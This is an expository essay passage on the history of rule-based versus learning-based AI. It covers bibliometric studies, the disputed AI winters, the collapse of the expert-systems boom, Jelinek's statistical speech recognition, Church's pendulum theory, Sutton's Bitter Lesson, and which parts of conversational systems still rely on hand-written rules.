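Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, tried to measure the rivalry between the two approaches. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for two sets of terms. The first set, which included "perceptron", "deep learning" and "artificial neural network", returned 106,278 publications, which they called connectionist, an older name for work on neural networks. The second set, which included "expert system", "knowledge representation" and "Prolog", returned 65,522, which they called symbolic.

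They then divided the number of cited publications on the connectionist side by the number on the symbolic side and plotted the ratio over time. *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of the article, describes the results for 1935 to 2005. The connectionist side led at first, the symbolic side led from the early 1960s, and the connectionist side took a clear lead again in the mid-1990s. The lead changed only twice in those 70 years, which is too few times to establish a regular cycle.

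The search also leaves out statistical terms, such as "hidden Markov model" and "Bayesian", so a paper on statistical speech recognition counts for neither side unless it mentions one of the listed terms. If 10 papers in a given year used neural networks, 5 used expert systems and 85 used statistics, neural networks would lead by two to one in this comparison, even though only a tenth of the papers used them.

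In the 1990s, neural networks may have beaten expert systems while losing to statistical machine learning, which the searches didn't cover. That would reconcile three accounts. Cardon and colleagues put neural networks clearly ahead by the middle of the decade, but Haigh writes that they remained marginal until the 2010s, and Church and Liberman write that statistical machine learning gradually overtook them in the 1990s.

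The terms "rule-based" and "business rule" are missing too. Adding them wouldn't help much, because companies seldom publish articles about the rules in their billing software.

Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors cited most in publications on artificial intelligence, linking those who were often cited together. An algorithm split the map neatly into two groups, which is better evidence that there were two camps. But the groups don't quite match their names, connectionist and symbolic. The connectionist group includes Vladimir Vapnik, whose statistical methods competed with neural networks. The symbolic group includes the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who were among symbolic AI's best-known critics.

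### The missing winter

The usual story also includes two "AI winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, when funding and interest fell sharply. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh argues that only the second happened.

His main evidence is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the AI winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

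People who believe in the first AI winter usually blame the Lighthill report of 1973, which criticised AI research in Britain. Haigh points out that a British research council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. That year, the US Congress also barred the military's research agency from funding work that had no direct military purpose. This probably hurt a few famous laboratories most, whose members later gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. According to TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh, insiders did not describe the late 1970s as a time of general retrenchment until the 1990s.

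Haigh's membership figures show that researchers weren't abandoning AI, but they don't show that funding held up, since a society can grow while its members' grants shrink. Even if there was a winter in the 1970s, it wouldn't be evidence of a swing between rules and learning, because symbolic methods dominated the field before and after it.

### How expert systems went out of fashion

The expert systems boom did end in a collapse, which Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). The boom owed much to government money, particularly after Edward Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the government invested heavily. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference that excessive expectations could end in disaster, with startups failing and researchers hurriedly renaming their projects, a prospect he said some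 people called the "AI winter".

The American military gave up its flagship AI project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert system software to depend less on scarce specialists had to hire new specialists to maintain it. By 1989, Digital, the owner of XCON, had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999.

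Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds some commercial reasons. Many suppliers sold "shells", which were expert systems without rules, although getting the rules was the expensive part. Even a program that worked might not save much. Doctors, for example, spend little of their time on diagnosis, so a program that diagnosed diseases didn't help them much. Several airline employees may handle the same reservation over several days, and they need a good database more than a program that reasons.

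Neural networks did not drive expert systems out of the market in any of these accounts. The leading AI textbooks of the period barely mentioned neural networks. According to Haigh, Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences because no attempt to start from a random network had met with any success.

Rules also stayed in use. In the 1990s the industry renamed the same basic idea "business logic" and used rules widely in network security. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. A count of research papers would therefore show a steep decline in rules while companies were still writing plenty of rules.

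### Jelinek and the turn to statistics

In the 1970s, most researchers believed that a program needed knowledge about the world to process language. They often illustrated this with pairs of sentences such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Only a reader who knows that fruit flies exist and time flies don't can tell that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second.

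A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek got around the problem. Its speech recogniser used a hidden Markov model, in which the sound is known and the words behind it are hidden. The program looks for the sequence of words $W$ that gives the largest value of

$$P(\text{sound} \mid W) \times P(W)$$

The first factor measures how well the sound fits the words. The second measures how likely the words are in English, and the group estimated it from how often one word follows another in a large body of text. Suppose a caller asks for "the cheapest fare". "Fare" and "fair" sound the same, so the first factor can't distinguish them. If the text contains "cheapest fare" 300 times and "cheapest fair" twice, the program chooses "fare" without needing any grammar or facts about airlines.

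It needed an enormous amount of text, which was hard to find before the web. According to Haigh, IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each one.

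IBM applied similar methods to translation in the late 1980s, and the rest of the field soon followed. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) cites an analysis of 16,500 papers that dates the start of the shift to 1988. Very few papers at the main computational linguistics conference were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were ten years later.

Learning from data therefore replaced hand-written rules in much of language research during an AI winter, about 20 years before deep learning arrived. Neural networks didn't start this change, and IBM didn't regard Jelinek's work as AI. When deep learning reached speech recognition, it replaced another learning method. According to an account that Haigh repeats, Hinton and two students, working at Microsoft in 2009, took a few months to match a system the company had been developing for more than a decade.

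The change also didn't reach every part of a conversational system at once. The telephone systems of the 2000s recognised speech statistically and then followed a dialogue graph that a designer had drawn by hand, so they don't fit neatly into either an age of rules or an age of learning.

### Rebellious students

Kenneth Church, who took part in the shift to statistical methods, suggested in 2011 that researchers change sides about every 20 years because each generation rebels against its teachers. In his scheme, "empiricists" learn from data and "rationalists" start from a theory of language or thought. Empiricists led in the 1950s, rationalists in the 1970s and empiricists again in the 1990s. He thought rationalism might return in the 2010s.

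He also had a practical reason to expect this. His generation had made progress by choosing easy problems, many of which a program can solve by looking at a few neighbouring words. This doesn't work for a sentence such as "The passengers on the delayed flight from Boston were angry", because a program that looks only at the previous two words, "from Boston", can't determine whether the next one should be "was" or "were". The linguist Noam Chomsky had made this kind of objection in the 1950s, and Church expected younger researchers to need it once the easy problems ran out. He worried that they wouldn't know about it, since the winning side of a debate tends to leave the losing side's arguments out of textbooks.

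Church admitted drawing the curve of the swings to make a point, without fitting it to data. One reviewer objected that a 20-year rhythm implies a rationalist peak in the 1930s, when both schools were prominent.

The forecast failed, because although young researchers did rebel and find ways to handle long sentences, they used neural networks instead of grammars. Church and Liberman acknowledged this in 2021 and called the metaphors of rebellions and pendulums "unfortunate", partly because there is usually room for both positions, and the same person sometimes holds both. Their revised list has empiricism in the 1990s followed by more empiricism in the 2010s.

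The cycle theory predicts little if it allows the next swing to come at any time, so treating hybrids such as Salesforce's Agent Script as the return to rationalism, a decade later than predicted, would do little to support it.

### Money and prestige

Another explanation is that the side with the money and authority decides which ideas look promising. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Mikel Olazaran interviewed people who had taken part in the argument over perceptrons. He says the controversy was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened 20 years later. He argues that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone doesn't end such a dispute. Once one side has won, it gains students, posts and funds, and the losers find it harder and harder to get a hearing.

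Many people took Minsky and Papert's proofs to show that researchers had to abandon neural networks altogether. In a 1996 article, Olazaran attributes this official interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources.

Haigh's columns contain much evidence for his view. In the 1960s the American military's research agency gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition between proposals. Haigh found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and Minsky had supervised three of them. A student elsewhere who learned AI from these books would have had little reason to try a neural network.

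Olazaran goes too far, though, in writing that a method's technical superiority results from winning the argument and so can't be the cause. A more accurate speech recogniser is more accurate no matter who funded it. Expert systems had money, prestige and government programmes on three continents, but still disappointed their buyers. Prestige can explain why so few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, but not why the networks worked so well when people returned to them.

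### Cheaper computing

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI moves in one direction. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps for a while, but as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it eventually do better. The lesson is bitter because researchers would like their understanding to matter more. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

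Sutton divides the field differently from Cardon and colleagues. He counts two general methods, learning and search, while they include papers on "minimax" and "tree search", which are ways for a program to look ahead in a game, in their symbolic corpus. They would class a chess program that wins by examining millions of positions as symbolic, while Sutton would count it as a success for computing power. He expects hand-built knowledge, such as a grandmaster's advice written out as rules, to lose.

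The history of speech recognition fits this well. If the price of computing halves every two years, a job that took eight hours in 1984 would take about four minutes on a machine of the same price in 1998, and about two seconds in 2012. But ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech by the end of the 1990s, so the programs must have improved as well.

Computer vision is another example. A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed for *La revanche des neurones* remembered the 2012 conference where one of Hinton's students presented a network that had beaten the best existing systems by about ten percentage points. Somebody asked Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, whether such models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, and the network also depended on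 fast graphics chips and 1.2 million labelled pictures, neither of which he had in the 1980s.

Cheaper computing also explains why rules came first, since they run well on slow machines. Even Minsky later wrote that early networks needed more computation and memory than was available at the time. Cheaper computing explains less about the expert systems bust, which had more to do with wages and maintenance. Computing power was also not enough on its own, because Jelinek needed his legal documents and multi-layer networks needed back-propagation. Of the three explanations, cheaper computing best accounts for the overall direction. Prestige probably delayed the changes and made them more abrupt.

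### Minsky's case for using both

Minsky had done much to discredit the perceptron, but he didn't want symbolic AI to win outright. He explained why in a 1990 essay, *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, which AI Magazine reprinted in 1991. He wrote that asking which approach was best was "simply a wrong question".

He thought both camps were wrong to try to explain intelligence with a few principles, as physicists explain motion, because the brain is more like a large collection of specialised parts that evolved over a very long time. Symbolic systems worked in narrow fields with reliable rules, so a robot could assemble complicated machinery in a factory but couldn't help with the housework. Neural networks were good at recognising patterns but poor at reasoning towards a goal, analysing sentences or keeping track of several things at once.

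In Minsky's example, someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, imagine how the movement feels, recall what usually happens when people give things, and guess at the motives. Minsky proposed machines that would keep several such representations at once, with a system for coordinating them. If the machine got stuck using one method, it could switch to another.

Part of this argument is now outdated. Minsky assumed that neural networks needed to be combined with symbolic systems because they reasoned poorly, but today's models write programs and solve open mathematical problems. He was criticising the loosely structured networks of 1990, though, and expected better-organised ones to do more.

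His other reason was that a system with only one way of representing things has no way to recover when it fails. This applies to a strong model as well as a weak one, which is why the booking record is a better check on "last night" than the model itself. The argument supports having a second source of information, but not splitting the work equally between rules and learning.

### Two booms compared

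If the pendulum were real, the language model boom should end as the expert systems boom did. Senator compared the two, partly by counting papers at AAAI, a leading AI conference:

| | Expert systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with the term in the title | 8 in 1980, 9 in 1982 | 2 in 2023, 72 in 2024, 264 in 2025 |
| Investment | about $1 billion in 1985 | more than $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI |
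| Source of knowledge | interviews with experts | text from the internet |
| Special hardware | made in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories | made by some of the world's richest companies |

The difference is a little smaller than it looks from these numbers, because the conference is much bigger than it was, the 2024 investment covers every kind of AI, and prices have roughly tripled since 1985. Even after adjusting for inflation, the later investment figure is more than 80 times the earlier one.

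Senator finds the two technologies alike in that both capture human knowledge and both attracted excited claims. He suggests that a boom can end in three ways, which he calls disillusionment, realism and explosion. In disillusionment, funding disappears and researchers avoid even the technology's name, as happened with expert systems. In realism, expectations sink gradually until people treat the technology as one component among others. In explosion, the technology meets the hopes for it and changes the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism but doesn't rule out explosion.

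The comparison is a useful warning about hype but a weak basis for predicting a collapse. Senator lists brittleness, a lack of common sense and an inability to learn among the failings of expert systems, and language models are much better in all three respects. A supplier can also sell the same model to an airline and a hospital, whereas a knowledge engineer had to start again with each new set of experts.

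Investors could still lose a lot of money. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh points out that European investors overbuilt America's railways in the 19th century, even though the railways transformed the country. A similar crash in AI would not give an airline a reason to go back to keyword scripts.

### The parts that learning has absorbed

Even perfectly regular swings between rules and learning wouldn't show that the middle is best. If doctors kept switching between two medicines that didn't work, half a dose of each wouldn't work either. A pendulum stops in the middle because of gravity and friction, but nothing in research corresponds to gravity.

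Sutton's account has a more definite implication, which is that hybrids are temporary. The hand-built parts should disappear one by one as learned systems take over their work. In conversational systems, many of them have:

| Job | Hand-built version | Usual method in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | linguists' rules | learned |
| Interpreting messages | ELIZA's keywords, the pattern lists of later bots | learned |
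| Making small talk | ALICE's 40,000 entries, Alquist's scripts | learned |
| Everyday knowledge | Cyc's millions of rules | mostly learned |
| Choosing the next step | GUS's frames, telephone dialogue graphs | learned in Alexa+ and Siri AI, partly fixed in CALM and Agent Script |
| Deciding who is owed a refund | business rules | still set by people, in code or plain English |
| Keeping records and making payments | databases and other ordinary software | unchanged |

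The first four jobs depend on knowledge that millions of people share and reveal whenever they speak or write. A network can learn it from enough examples, so Sutton's lesson applies fully.

A refund policy is a different kind of knowledge because the airline chose it, and could have set the limit at 48 hours instead of 24. A larger model trained on more text can better predict what airlines usually do, but it can't determine this airline's policy or when a passenger bought a ticket. That information has to come from outside the model, however cheap computing becomes.

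A learned model could still replace the program that applies the policy. The airline would then write its rules in English and let the model apply them, as some companies already do. In the tax experiments, GPT-5.1 hardly needed Prolog for the original sums, though some other strong models still benefited from it when the figures in the law changed.

But there is little to gain from making a language model do what a program already does well. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token it writes, while an ordinary program can compare 26 hours with 24 in a single step. Lower computing prices make both cheaper to run. Haigh noticed that chatbots were "rapidly becoming user interfaces" for systems that work by entirely different methods, and language models have learned to call programs for timers, payments and proof checking instead of replacing them.

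Choosing the next step is the job the companies still disagree about, so it is the best place to test Sutton's prediction. Fixed steps help Salesforce's customers because models skip instructions. If a model followed each of 20 instructions 99.95% of the time instead of 99%, it would follow all 20 in about 99% of conversations instead of 82%, again assuming independent errors. For many companies, most fixed steps would then no longer be worth maintaining, though a bank might still want to keep a few.
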